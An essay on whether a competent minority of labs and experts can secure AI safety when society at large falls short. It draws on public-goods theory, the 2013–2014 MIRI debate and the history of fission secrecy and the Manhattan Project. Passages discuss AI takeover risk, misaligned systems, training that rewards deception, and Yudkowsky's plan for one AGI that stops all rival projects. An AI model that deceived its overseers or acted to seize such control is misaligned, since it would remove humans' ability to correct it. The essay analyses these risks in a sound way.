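# Can a competent few make AI safe if society at large is not up to it?

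## The question and where it came from

Civilizational adequacy is the ability of a society's institutions as a whole to see a danger and do what is needed in time. In writing about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the term comes up in a disagreement over who has to be competent for the technology to turn out well. Some think that legislatures, courts, markets and voters, as well as engineers, must handle it competently as a whole society. Others think it is enough that the key actors do. Key actors are the people and bodies whose decisions directly shape how advanced AI is built. They are the leading frontier labs (companies that train the most capable AI models), a few officials and a small number of technical experts. A competent minority consists of the key actors who understand the danger and act well on it when most of society does not.

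The danger discussed in most of this literature is loss of control. An AI system more capable than its makers might pursue aims they did not intend, and people might then be unable to stop it. Alignment is the technical work of preventing this.

People who doubt that good intentions at the top will be enough usually point to race pressure, the incentive to cut back on safety or avoid delay because a rival may get there first. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), companies may sincerely mean to put safety first and still face shareholders who want corners cut. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company pays the whole cost of a safety measure but gets only part of the benefit, so each company has some reason to let the others pay.

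One reason to concentrate on the few is that treating AI safety as everybody's responsibility may dilute the accountability of the developers and states with the most leverage, as Blomquist and colleagues warn. But Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that somebody outside the labs has to be ready to respond, because even prevention that works about 99% of the time is unlikely to contain every failure. Mengesha also notes that no single actor has authority over labs, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and regulators together.

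### What a minority might do

A competent minority might find out how to build advanced AI safely, which takes talent, money and time but nobody else's agreement. It might hold back itself, by delaying a system or declining to release it. This takes only its own decision, but it alone bears the disadvantage while its rivals carry on. Or it might make others hold back, through law, agreement, persuasion or superior technology. This requires either power over them or terms that they would rather accept than refuse.

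Economists have terms for such differences. A public good is a benefit open to everyone, including those who did nothing to supply it. Traditional theory assumed that the amount available is the sum of the community members' contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, observed that contributions can also combine in other ways. If n actors contribute x₁, …, xₙ, the amount X that everyone enjoys is the smallest contribution, min(x₁, …, xₙ), under the weakest-link rule and the largest, max(x₁, …, xₙ), under the best-shot rule.

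The economist Scott Barrett applied the distinction to relations between states. His book *Why cooperate?* has a chapter each on single best efforts, weakest links and aggregate efforts. In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), he uses polio to illustrate the difference between the first two. American researchers developed the vaccines with American charitable money, and the whole world uses them. Eradication depends on every country, because one that fails to eliminate the disease undoes the work of all the rest.

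A best-shot task, such as finding a method that others can copy, succeeds for everyone if a single actor does it well. Not releasing something dangerous is a weakest-link task, because it fails for everyone if a single actor does it badly. A threshold task falls between the two and succeeds once enough actors take part, even if some do not. Barrett describes technologies that work this way. Once enough countries have adopted one, it may be in the remaining countries' interest to adopt it too, without enforcement.

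Blomquist and colleagues apply these types to AI. They class breakthroughs in formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified) as best-shot work and unsafe development in any one place as a weakest-link problem. The types don't fit AI perfectly. A lab may find a sound alignment method that its rivals ignore because it is slow or expensive, so adoption isn't a best-shot task even though discovery is. Research that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, in which case a lab that shares its results speeds up the race it wanted to slow.

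The number of actors whose restraint matters can also change. While only one lab can build a dangerous system, only that lab has to hold back. As other labs catch up, they have to hold back too. If one of them publishes the system's trained parameters as an open-weight model, anyone with the hardware can run or alter it, and the others cannot undo the release by holding back later.

### Five actors, each 90% reliable

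Suppose that five key actors each have an independent 90% chance of acting well. A best-shot task fails only if all five fail, so its chance of success is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%. A weakest-link task succeeds only if all five act well, so its chance is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With twenty such actors, that drops to about 12%. For a weakest-link task with five actors to have a 90% chance of success, each actor would have to be about 98% reliable.

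It is generous to assume that the five actors decide independently, because frontier labs hire from the same pool of researchers, answer to similar investors and watch the same competitors. An error by one may well be repeated by the others for the same reasons. A simple model assumes that all five make the same decision together in half of all cases and decide independently in the rest, with each actor still acting well 90% of the time.

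| Task | Independent | Alike in half of cases | Always alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-shot: at least one of five acts well | 99.999% | 95% | 90% |
| Threshold: at least four of five act well | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Weakest-link: all five act well | 59% | 75% | 90% |

When attempts at the best-shot task are correlated, having several of them protects much less against failure, and the chance of failure rises from one in 100,000 to one in 20. Five labs pursuing the same approach to alignment for the same reasons amount to little more than one attempt.

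Correlation appears to help on the weakest-link task only because the example keeps every actor at 90%. Race pressure is a shared cause that also lowers the average. If it lowered each actor to 70%, the task would succeed 17% of the time with independent actors and at most 70% of the time, however correlated they were.

The comparison so far treats failure as a matter of chance, and it reverses once motives are considered. Hirshleifer showed that communities tend to undersupply a public good more severely under the best-shot rule than under the weakest-link rule. An actor who slacks on a weakest-link task reduces the amount of the good it receives itself, whereas on a best-shot task it can wait for somebody else to act. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this prediction in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) and found strong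 support. Best-shot tasks can therefore succeed despite widespread incompetence, but they are vulnerable to free-riding.

According to Barrett, somebody will probably provide the good anyway if the actor who gains most from it would gain more than the whole effort costs. The United States gained enough from a polio vaccine to justify paying the whole cost itself. No rich country stands to gain as much from a vaccine against a tropical disease, and such vaccines have lagged. By the same reasoning, a lab has good commercial reasons to pay for the part of alignment that makes today's products reliable, and weaker reasons to pay for the part that matters only with far more capable systems.

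The more optimistic result for weakest-link tasks also holds only if nobody gains by failing to do their part, a condition that race pressure violates. Even without a race, such tasks can come close to failing. Smallpox eradication cost about $100 million more than controlling the disease would have, and it saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. Barrett concludes that countries' incentives were similar enough for coordination to suffice, yet some poor countries lacked the means to eliminate the disease by themselves, and he cites the campaign's historians as saying that it only narrowly succeeded.

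### The debate of 2013 and 2014

Luke Muehlhauser asked in 2013 whether the world's elite decision-makers could manage the arrival of human-level AI without unusual efforts by people specially worried about it. At the time, he directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California that works on alignment. He saw grounds for doubt in the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War. He still set out an argument for hope, and credited its basic structure to Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk. Muehlhauser did not endorse the argument, and Shulman did not necessarily agree with its details.

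The argument starts from the premise that if visible signals precede advanced AI, elites will probably take safety measures. In its favour, governments had dealt effectively with the risk from asteroids and were spending heavily on climate change, even though self-interest gives much less reason to act on climate change than on a machine that threatens everyone. Muehlhauser replied that elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning.

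Later experiments partly support him. In these games, players pay into a common fund, and everyone suffers a loss if the fund falls short of some threshold. Mengesha, who applies the games to frontier labs, notes that cooperation collapses when players do not know the threshold, even if they understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. A warning that narrows the range of possible thresholds may not restore cooperation. In one version, reported in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a group had to raise $132 to be certain of safety, and groups did not take this precautionary course. The experimenters suggest that uncertainty might have to shrink to between 10% and 30% of the threshold value before groups act collectively. A government facing a real catastrophe may behave differently from players in a game for small sums, but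 few warnings about AI are precise enough to narrow the uncertainty that far.

The next premise is that visible signals are likely, because conceptual insights usually need years of adjustment before they work, performance in fields such as vision and speech had improved mostly smoothly, and observers could chart AI systems' growing ability to improve AI. Muehlhauser put the chance of no visible signals at more than 10%. That objection was modest even then, and it has held up less well than the others, since AI companies now announce benchmark results with each new model. How people respond to those results is still an open question.

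The last premise is that safety measures, once taken, will be good enough. The supporting reasons are that leaders can find the best experts by crude markers such as Nobel prizes, early AI systems can help solve the safety problems of later ones, and arms races are not insurmountable. Muehlhauser thought the measures would probably fall short. *Best practices already exist*, a later contribution to the same dispute, attributes the shortfall more to a lack of will than to a lack of knowledge. It cites a 2024 rating of companies' risk management in which even Anthropic, a lab founded with safety as its stated purpose, scored only 35%, and one researcher's list of about 40 helpful and fairly easy measures that companies had not adopted.

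The argument works only if all three premises are true. Someone who thinks each premise is 80% likely, given that the earlier ones are true, should put the chance of success by this route at only about 51%.

Muehlhauser's answer was "probably not", and he collected other people's answers in a follow-up, *Elites and AI* (Muehlhauser, 2013). One of the optimists, Jonah Sinick, who had worked for the charity evaluator GiveWell, noted that states had used only two nuclear weapons although more than 10,000 existed. He added that people who don't care about the far future would still want to avoid a catastrophe in their own lifetimes, and that powerful people tend to be the most rational.

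Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, relied less on the quality of leaders. He expected it to become clear, perhaps years in advance, that AI able to compete with people in every area was close, and that researchers and governments would turn to safety as this became clear. They would face each control problem after a slightly easier one with slightly lower stakes. As long as control remained unsatisfactory, the incentive to improve it would be comparable to the incentive to make systems more capable. Much of this depends on whether people can detect failures of control while those failures still do little harm. Wei Dai, a cryptographer and one of the pessimists, expected AI to progress steadily and appear safe until people rushed to slow it down, probably too late.

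The sharpest disagreement in the collection is over whether the threat of shared ruin deters anyone. Anna Salamon of MIRI argued that somebody would have profited if Germany had got the atomic bomb first, while nobody profits from an AI that kills everyone, so all parties have a reason to cooperate. The economist James Miller thought that rival armies could see the danger and still hurry, because each would prefer a risky win to a rival's win. He compared investors to gamblers considering a horse that has poor odds but whose loss would end the world. A sensible gambler would bet everything on the horse, because money would be worthless if it lost.

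Miller's gambler cannot change the odds of the race. A shareholder in an AI company is in roughly the same position, but the head of a leading lab can change the odds. Salamon's incentive should therefore matter most to the key actors themselves. That is a reason to rely on them, although the incentive does not affect the rivalry between armies.

In 2014 the discussion moved from elites to civilization as a whole. MIRI's *AGI outcomes and civilizational competence* concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of human work. The essay distinguishes the difficulty of controlling AGI from civilization's competence to do it, and is pessimistic about both. It argues that people usually fail dozens or hundreds of times before they get something hard right, but may have only a few attempts with AGI. Its main example of poor competence is organ donation. Countries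 that enrol donors by default get far more of them, and most people who hear this agree that other countries should adopt the policy but won't.

The essay also borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. Hockey players who were free to choose went without helmets because this gave them a slight advantage over opponents who wore them, though nearly all would have voted for a helmet rule in a secret ballot. Competing labs may likewise favor a rule requiring caution but not be cautious without one.

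The essay's most direct challenge to a competent minority is that even if the first teams to build AGI design it wisely, later and less wise teams will find it easier to follow them. The best-known image of this idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published that year, which the essay quotes. Bostrom compared humanity before an explosion of machine intelligence to small children playing with a bomb. A sensible child would put it down and fetch an adult, but there are many children, each with a separate trigger, and no adult. Bostrom thought the chance that all of them would show sense was almost negligible. This is a pure weakest-link task, but only if every group can set off the explosion. Where a handful of labs are far ahead, most groups cannot yet do so.

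MIRI conceded that the question was unsettled. A pessimist in 1950 might have predicted all-out nuclear war within half a century and would have been wrong. If the world could handle AGI as it had handled CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, there might be more urgent work than alignment theory. Muehlhauser had already asked for historical cases to examine in 2013, suggesting nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA and CFCs, among others.

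### A standard for one project, and a case for muddling through

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, asked instead what a single AGI project would have to be like to deserve anyone's trust. He wrote his answer, *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, in November 2017 for a researcher who had asked him, and published it in May 2022. It sets out the requirements in graded levels, from "token" through "improving" to "adequate" and sometimes beyond.

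| Dimension | Token | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody who rejects the very idea of alignment holds power over the project | Everyone in command, including the board, understands the danger and would let technical leaders keep the means to erase the system |
| Research closure | Staff may decline to publish, at some personal cost | Everyone accepts secrecy, and staff see only what they need |
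| Operational security | Strangers cannot wander through the building | Major governments cannot quietly steal the code without an unusual effort |
| Common good commitment | Leaders speak vaguely of sharing the benefits | Leaders have an explicit long-run commitment to human values and put avoiding harm to humanity first |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders dimly see that AI will not simply obey | A technical lead able to invent deep safety measures has almost unlimited backing |
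| Resources | The project can attract donors and good researchers | The project is two years ahead of anyone else |

Yudkowsky thought a project would need this lead because he expected it to spend at least a year with a powerful system that it could not yet use safely, but that anyone willing to strip out the safeguards could use to destroy the world. A careful team would need to work undisturbed for that year. It would also need to keep its ideas secret, since he guessed that a rival who obtained them could build an unsafe version with a tenth of the labour.

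A project that falls short on any one dimension falls short overall. Yudkowsky notes that if a project with adequate secrecy merges with one whose secrecy is only improving, the merged project's secrecy is only improving. A project with a 90% chance of being adequate on each of six independent dimensions would have a 53% chance of being adequate on all of them.

How the project uses its lead matters as much as having one. Yudkowsky wanted it to build the least powerful AGI that could stop the next project from destroying the world. One actor could then make all the others hold back, which would turn a weakest-link task into a best-shot one. The drawback is that a single authority would hold a veto over every later use of AGI, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that its values could determine humanity's future for good or ill.

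In 2017 he judged that no existing project was close to the standard, and he put OpenAI and DeepMind, two of the leading labs, at the bottom of the scale for alignment mindset. He also admitted that he could not tell an organisation weak in alignment mindset how to improve, other than by trusting him or his colleague Nate Soares, which makes the standard hard for an outsider to apply. By the time of *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* he had given up on the plan as well. He thought that a handful of coordinated projects, or even major governments unwilling to risk nuclear war, could not prevent somebody else from building a lethal AGI three months to two years later.

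Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, disputed this kind of pessimism. His earlier accounts of success had depended on a leading lab and a monitoring organisation making many good choices. In *Success without dignity* (2023), he asked what would happen without those choices. He assumed that the communities working on catastrophic AI risk would grow no larger or more influential and would produce no surprising insights, but still put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than 10%.

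The path Karnofsky sketched starts with AI of roughly human ability. Aligning such systems might be easy, and companies might take helpful precautions for ordinary reasons such as fear of lawsuits. They could train some AI systems to find faults in others, or search hard for inputs that make a model misbehave. Karnofsky thought the models of early 2023 were fairly favourable for safety because they had learned mostly by imitating human text, with little of the results-based training that can reward deception, although he guessed this would get worse.

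Someone else could still deploy a dangerous system. By then, aligned AI systems could greatly outnumber misaligned ones and do much of the safety research. They might produce a cheap alignment method that everybody adopts, or a demonstration of danger strong enough to lead to strict regulation. They might also become so good at finding and closing security holes that people could contain even very capable AI. Part of this hope depends on a best-shot task and part on government action, but none of it requires most institutions to behave well most of the time.

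Karnofsky granted three main objections. AI might move from human level to far beyond it too fast, even human-level systems might have ambitious aims of their own, and a few misaligned systems might do fatal damage despite being outnumbered. He thought each was less than 50% likely, but together they could still make success unlikely. If the three are independent and any one would prevent success, a probability of just under 50% for each leaves a little over a 12% chance of success, close to the minimum he claimed.

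In support of his outlook, he argued that most successful human ventures in history look like "dumpster fires" from close up. He included smallpox eradication, which did come close to failing. He added that a bed net full of holes is not the same thing as a case of malaria. That comparison helps his argument only to the extent that people can survive the gaps in their protection. The smallpox campaign could at least fail in one place and try again there, but Yudkowsky doubted whether people would get a second try with AGI.

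Both men described their difference with a logistic curve, an S-shaped line relating the quality of a response to its chance of success. On the standard curve, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a one-unit improvement from the middle raises the chance from 50% to 73%. The same improvement from x = −7 raises it from about 0.1% to 0.25%. Yudkowsky placed the world of 2017 on the flat bottom of the curve, where only an extraordinary project would make a noticeable difference. Karnofsky placed the world of 2023 on the slope, where security work, monitoring, clear communication and a good reputation with regulators would each improve the odds, even if people did them imperfectly.

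## Physicists who kept fission research secret, 1939–1942

In one of the cases Muehlhauser suggests, a few physicists tried to slow the spread of nuclear weapons before any government had taken charge of the subject. Their only way to do this was to stop publishing.

At the end of 1938, scientists in Germany discovered nuclear fission, in which a uranium nucleus struck by a neutron splits in two and releases energy. If each split also released more than one neutron on average, those neutrons could split more nuclei and might set off a chain reaction. Nobody yet knew whether fission released that many neutrons, and only a few laboratories were equipped to find out.

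Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with one another. He wrote in a letter that he expected many people to find this premature "until it will be too late to take any action" (quoted in Spencer Weart, *Scientists with a secret*, 1976). Britain's leading physicists were unimpressed, and they had some reason to be, since Szilard had taken out a secret patent on a chain reaction that depended on a nuclear process nobody had ever observed. The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks that people who took Szilard for a crank at that stage were perhaps right (Grace, *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, 2014). His colleagues could not easily have known in 1935 that he would turn out to belong to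 a competent minority.

### The attempt of spring 1939

News of fission reached New York in January 1939. Szilard, by then living there, asked Enrico Fermi to help keep further work quiet. Fermi, an Italian refugee and the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the possibility was real and taking precautions.

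Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris was the most likely to detect the neutrons first, and Szilard wrote to him on 2 February. In reminiscences published in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard remembered telling him that nothing should be published if fission released neutrons. The letter itself, which survives in the correspondence of Joliot and Szilard, was much more tentative. Szilard called it a precaution in case he later sent a cable, said that physicists in New York had reached no definite conclusions, and asked for Joliot-Curie's opinion. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris. He mentioned that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was, but did not bring up secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea of secrecy, and in March they announced in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

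By then the Columbia physicists had found the same thing. On 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, they sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, which handled nearly all important American work in physics. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to wait.

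When Fermi heard of the French announcement, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible. He also thought Columbia could withhold its results even if the French kept publishing. Joliot-Curie would have to stop publishing too, because the Americans could read his results while he could not read theirs. This argument had some force because Szilard wanted physicists to stop publishing, not to stop working. A laboratory that kept its results secret would not fall behind in its research, though it risked losing credit for its discoveries.

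On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist, cabled a definite proposal to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, which would establish who had discovered what and when, but the journals would delay printing them until they were sure that publication would do no harm. In the meantime, cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts.

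Two prominent British physicists quickly backed the plan, and *Nature* and the Royal Society seemed likely to cooperate. Niels Bohr, who was visiting from Copenhagen, doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he went along with the plan. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold future papers. Eugene Wigner, another organiser, warned a British colleague that American scientists might suffer if they alone followed the procedure.

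The French replied around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". They had learned that a news agency, Science Service, had told the American press in February about the Washington group's work. Szilard answered that this work concerned a harmless side effect and that the group had since agreed to cooperate. Joliot-Curie cabled back that he favoured publishing now.

In a letter of 19 April, Joliot-Curie accepted the principle of a pact but gave two reasons for his decision. He thought a pact could work only if it included every laboratory able to take up the question, and journals and newspapers were already discussing the energy that fission might release. His colleagues later remembered other reasons, which Weart collected. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and the team could hardly imagine everyone keeping to an unprecedented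 pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. They also feared that if somebody else published first, they would struggle to raise money for developing nuclear power. These memories are consistent with the letter, since a team that expects its rivals to break a pact has good reason to publish first.

According to Weart, when the French team first detected the neutrons, only Columbia was carrying out a similar experiment, although both the French and Fermi believed that scientists everywhere were hard at work on the problem. If both groups had kept quiet, the result might have stayed private for a while. Because they thought they had many rivals, both underestimated what their own restraint could achieve.

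The refusal led George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, to decide that secrecy was hopeless, and the American papers were published. Keeping the result secret was a weakest-link task, so a single holdout was enough to make it fail.

On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that chain reactions were a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and two other physicists wrote independently to the War Office. Official research followed in both countries, and the paper may have had a similar effect in the Soviet Union.

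Weart concludes that the campaign came "within an inch of success", but success would probably have meant a delay at most. German physicists already knew about fission and could have looked for the neutrons themselves, and the manuscripts passing between four countries might well have leaked. Delaying the letters to the German authorities would still have been useful, because war was less than five months away.

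### How Breit's committee succeeded in 1940

Szilard did not give up, and in July 1939 he wrote to Joliot-Curie that the really dangerous questions had not come up yet and that it might be possible later to establish "a sort of second line of defense". After war broke out in September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Physicists in the United States, which was neutral, continued to publish much as before.

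Szilard began by withholding his own work. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* detailed calculations for a nuclear reactor and asked the editor not to print them until further notice. The unpublished paper was also a way to put pressure on Washington. *The crucial letter that started the nuclear arms race* (2012) reproduces a letter in which Albert Einstein pointed out that the paper would appear in print unless somebody held it up. But the government's uranium committee did nothing about secrecy. Szilard had suggested a fund to compensate young physicists who gave up publications their careers depended on. At a meeting in late April, the only response he got was an admiral's suggestion that the scientists censor themselves.

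Szilard therefore kept persuading people one at a time. Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, held back his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish a measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. Fermi lost his temper, but kept the figure secret after Pegram asked him to. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper predicting the element later named plutonium.

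This approach failed whenever an author did not realise that a result was sensitive. In June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, on work closely related to Turner's prediction. They had not seen the work's connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested.

Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin found a better method, a committee to control publication. He had heard the case for secrecy in long conversations with Szilard and Wigner. He had also recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, which gave him a place in its National Research Council, and he proposed the committee there. Smyth's official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, dates the proposal to April 1940, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June.

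Breit became chairman of the subcommittee on uranium and, on his own initiative, wrote to the editors of scientific journals, asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them. The committee would circulate the papers by mail, release the harmless ones and show the others only to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. The editors agreed, and within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government participation. This was about a year and a half before the United States entered the war.

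The war had changed people's minds, though not by itself. Ernest Lawrence, the leading physicist at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. France was collapsing while Breit was writing his letters. By then Europe had been at war for nine months, and American journals had kept publishing fission research for most of that time.

Breit's committee also made the task easier, because it needed to persuade only the editors, while Szilard had needed to find and persuade every author. Authors no longer had to recognise the danger in their own results, because a reviewer who knew the whole field could do it for them. Such a reviewer would probably have stopped the Berkeley letter.

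The 1939 plan had already used submission dates to protect priority for withheld work. Breit added a promise of eventual publication and an organisation that authors could hold to it. The *Physical Review* kept that promise in March 1946, when its editor, John Tate, forwarded a group of voluntarily withheld papers for publication, in a letter printed by APS News (2024). War, central review and the promise of credit all came within a few months of each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

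The 1940 plan was also less ambitious. British scientists had already stopped publishing on fission, and members of the French team escaped to England when France fell. Breit only had to get American journals to adopt the same secrecy as countries that American physicists already favoured. He did not need a rival's consent, and the plan did not restrain German or Soviet research.

Wellerstein told Grace that Szilard's 1939 campaign had "a modest amount of success", but he considers it Szilard's most important contribution because it led to lasting institutions. The physicists got the restraint they wanted but did not keep control of it. Individual self-censorship developed into review by journals, then into government secrecy under civilians and, by 1943, into the military secrecy of the bomb project. Those who set up the early arrangements expected them to be temporary. A Science for the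 People review of Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data* describes the state's secrecy as growing one step at a time, starting from the need to keep the bomb from Nazi Germany.

### The dispute over graphite

The best-known claim about what secrecy achieved concerns Fermi's measurement of carbon. The reactors then under study needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Two candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce. In 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbed few neutrons. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many. The German project turned to heavy water and never had enough of it.

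Weart suggested that if the American figure had appeared in print, "the course of World War II might conceivably have been changed". Richard Rhodes, who wrote a standard history of the atomic bomb, also thought the graphite measurement might have diverted the German programme. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, quote and dispute his view, using the German physicists' wartime reports.

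They found that Bothe's figure was too high, but that he was right that the graphite he tested was unsuitable. It contained more boron, a strong absorber of neutrons, than any graphite considered for Fermi's experiments. Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, reported the boron in April 1941, only three months after Bothe's test. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the impurities but still ruled graphite out because it thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make. Good raw material was scarce, and steelmaking had priority for the coke used to make graphite. The army also wanted work that would soon produce something useful.

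The Americans nearly made the same decision. Within two weeks of Bothe, Fermi ran much the same test and was equally puzzled by the result, and he and Szilard seriously considered other moderators. According to Park and colleagues, the United States kept graphite because it had an unusually pure raw material and a government willing to take over a manufacturer's capacity. They also think Fermi's encouraging 1940 figure was partly due to experimental error. The figure happened to match what Werner Heisenberg, the leading German theorist, had predicted in 1939, so publishing it would have given the Germans a value they had already considered.

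If the figure had been published, they might still have looked sooner and harder for impurities. But publication would not have supplied pure material or changed the army's unwillingness to spend scarce coke on a reactor. Secrecy may have delayed the German project somewhat, but there is little evidence that it determined the choice of heavy water. Germany's own secrecy may also have been a handicap, since the army distributed reports only to those it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's finding directly. British researchers also lacked the American figure, and Weart notes that they too regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

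### Flerov notices the silence

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, searched foreign journals for fission research. He had co-discovered spontaneous fission, in which a nucleus splits without being struck. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published anything on fission for two years. He inferred that they were working on a bomb. He wrote to Igor Kurchatov, a leading Soviet nuclear physicist. According to the Nuclear Museum, he got no reply and then wrote to Stalin.

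The gap was easy to see. *Time* reported that the National Academy of Sciences had announced "voluntary censorship" of American scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* had so little open research to print that it came out once a month instead of twice. Breit's committee had released some harmless papers on fission, but evidently too few to disguise the change.

Flerov's letter has become famous, but it was probably one of several influences on Soviet leaders. The physicist V.A. Maslov had already urged a military programme in February 1941, in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, despite strong criticism of the idea from leading scientists in Moscow. He relied mainly on research from abroad. The authorities recalled Flerov from the front only in 1943, once intelligence had confirmed that the West had a nuclear project, according to Scientific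 Russia's short profile of him, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

Maslov had based his argument on foreign physicists' publications, while Flerov pointed out that they had stopped publishing. Szilard's plan had excluded laboratories in dictatorships from the start, so it gave Soviet physicists no reason to hold back and no assurance about what the others were doing. Censorship could still keep particular results from them, but by 1942 it had also given Flerov, at least, grounds for urging Stalin to start a programme.

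## The Manhattan Project and the hydrogen bomb decision

The American atomic bomb work that Flerov had inferred became the Manhattan Project in late 1942, when the Army took it over. By the summer of 1945 the project had produced three bombs. People often cite it as evidence that a small, brilliant group working in secret can achieve what an ordinary society cannot. According to Wellerstein's *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013), somebody calls for a new one almost every week, for cancer, solar power or cybersecurity.

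Very few people made the main decisions. But they drew on the world's largest economy, and building the bomb did not give them control over its use.

### Half a million workers

In June 1944 the Manhattan Project had 125,310 people on its payroll. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, takes this figure from a once-secret personnel report and points out that it understates how many people worked on the project overall, because workers kept leaving. At Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, about 20% of the construction workforce turned over every month. Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people worked on the wartime bombs, or roughly one American in 250.

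In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the philosopher Toby Ord reviews the project for what it might teach developers of other powerful technologies. He puts American spending up to August 1945 at $1.83 billion, about 0.75% of a year's national income. Two-thirds went on construction. Oak Ridge, Tennessee, took 60% of the budget, mostly for its uranium plants, and Hanford took 20%. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the most famous physicists worked, took 4%.

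Industrial companies did most of this work. DuPont built and ran Hanford, while Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran the largest plants at Oak Ridge. Wellerstein, in *The Manhattan Project*, counts several hundred sites, including more than two dozen universities, and cites an estimate that in 1943 the project was using over half of the Army's construction labour and steel. Oak Ridge alone used about 1% of the country's electricity. The Army chose the site mainly because it could get that electricity from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency founded in 1933 for quite different purposes.

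Few of the workers knew what they were making. *Life* magazine guessed in 1945 that perhaps a thousand people knew the work involved atoms and a few dozen understood its full meaning, according to PBS's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* Both guesses look too low, since Ord cites an estimate of 6,000 to 10,000 scientists on the project, at least a third of them at Los Alamos, and 70 people signed a single petition about the bomb in July 1945. Wellerstein estimates that fewer than a dozen people had any say in policy.

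Most members of Congress were not told about the Manhattan Project. Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of wartime research, told President Franklin Roosevelt that defending the budget before a congressional committee would ruin the project's secrecy. Roosevelt paid for the early work from discretionary funds. Later, a small group of legislators approved the money and kept their colleagues quiet. Officials turned away others who asked questions, including Senator Harry Truman. The cost rose to five times Bush's first estimate of $400 million without any public debate.

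### What the few could not have done elsewhere

Ord treats the war as something of a natural experiment, because all five major powers he considers looked into building a bomb. Britain's experience is the most useful for judging what a competent minority can do without a large state's spare resources. In early 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists working in Britain, calculated that a bomb would need far less uranium than earlier estimates had suggested. Britain's MAUD committee concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible and estimated that a plant would cost $20 million. The American plants for the same material cost more than 40 times as much, so although Britain had the insight first, it could not have afforded to use it during the war.

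The British sent their findings to Washington, where Lyman Briggs, the head of the American uranium committee, put them away without showing them to his scientists. Months later Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist from the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He won over Ernest Lawrence and others, who then persuaded the government to commit itself. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the United States would have had a bomb during the war without British help.

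Frisch and Peierls had completed a best-shot task. Turning their result into a weapon required workers, construction capacity and money that Britain could not spare in 1941. Wellerstein considers the military, the civilian government, industry and the universities all necessary to the outcome.

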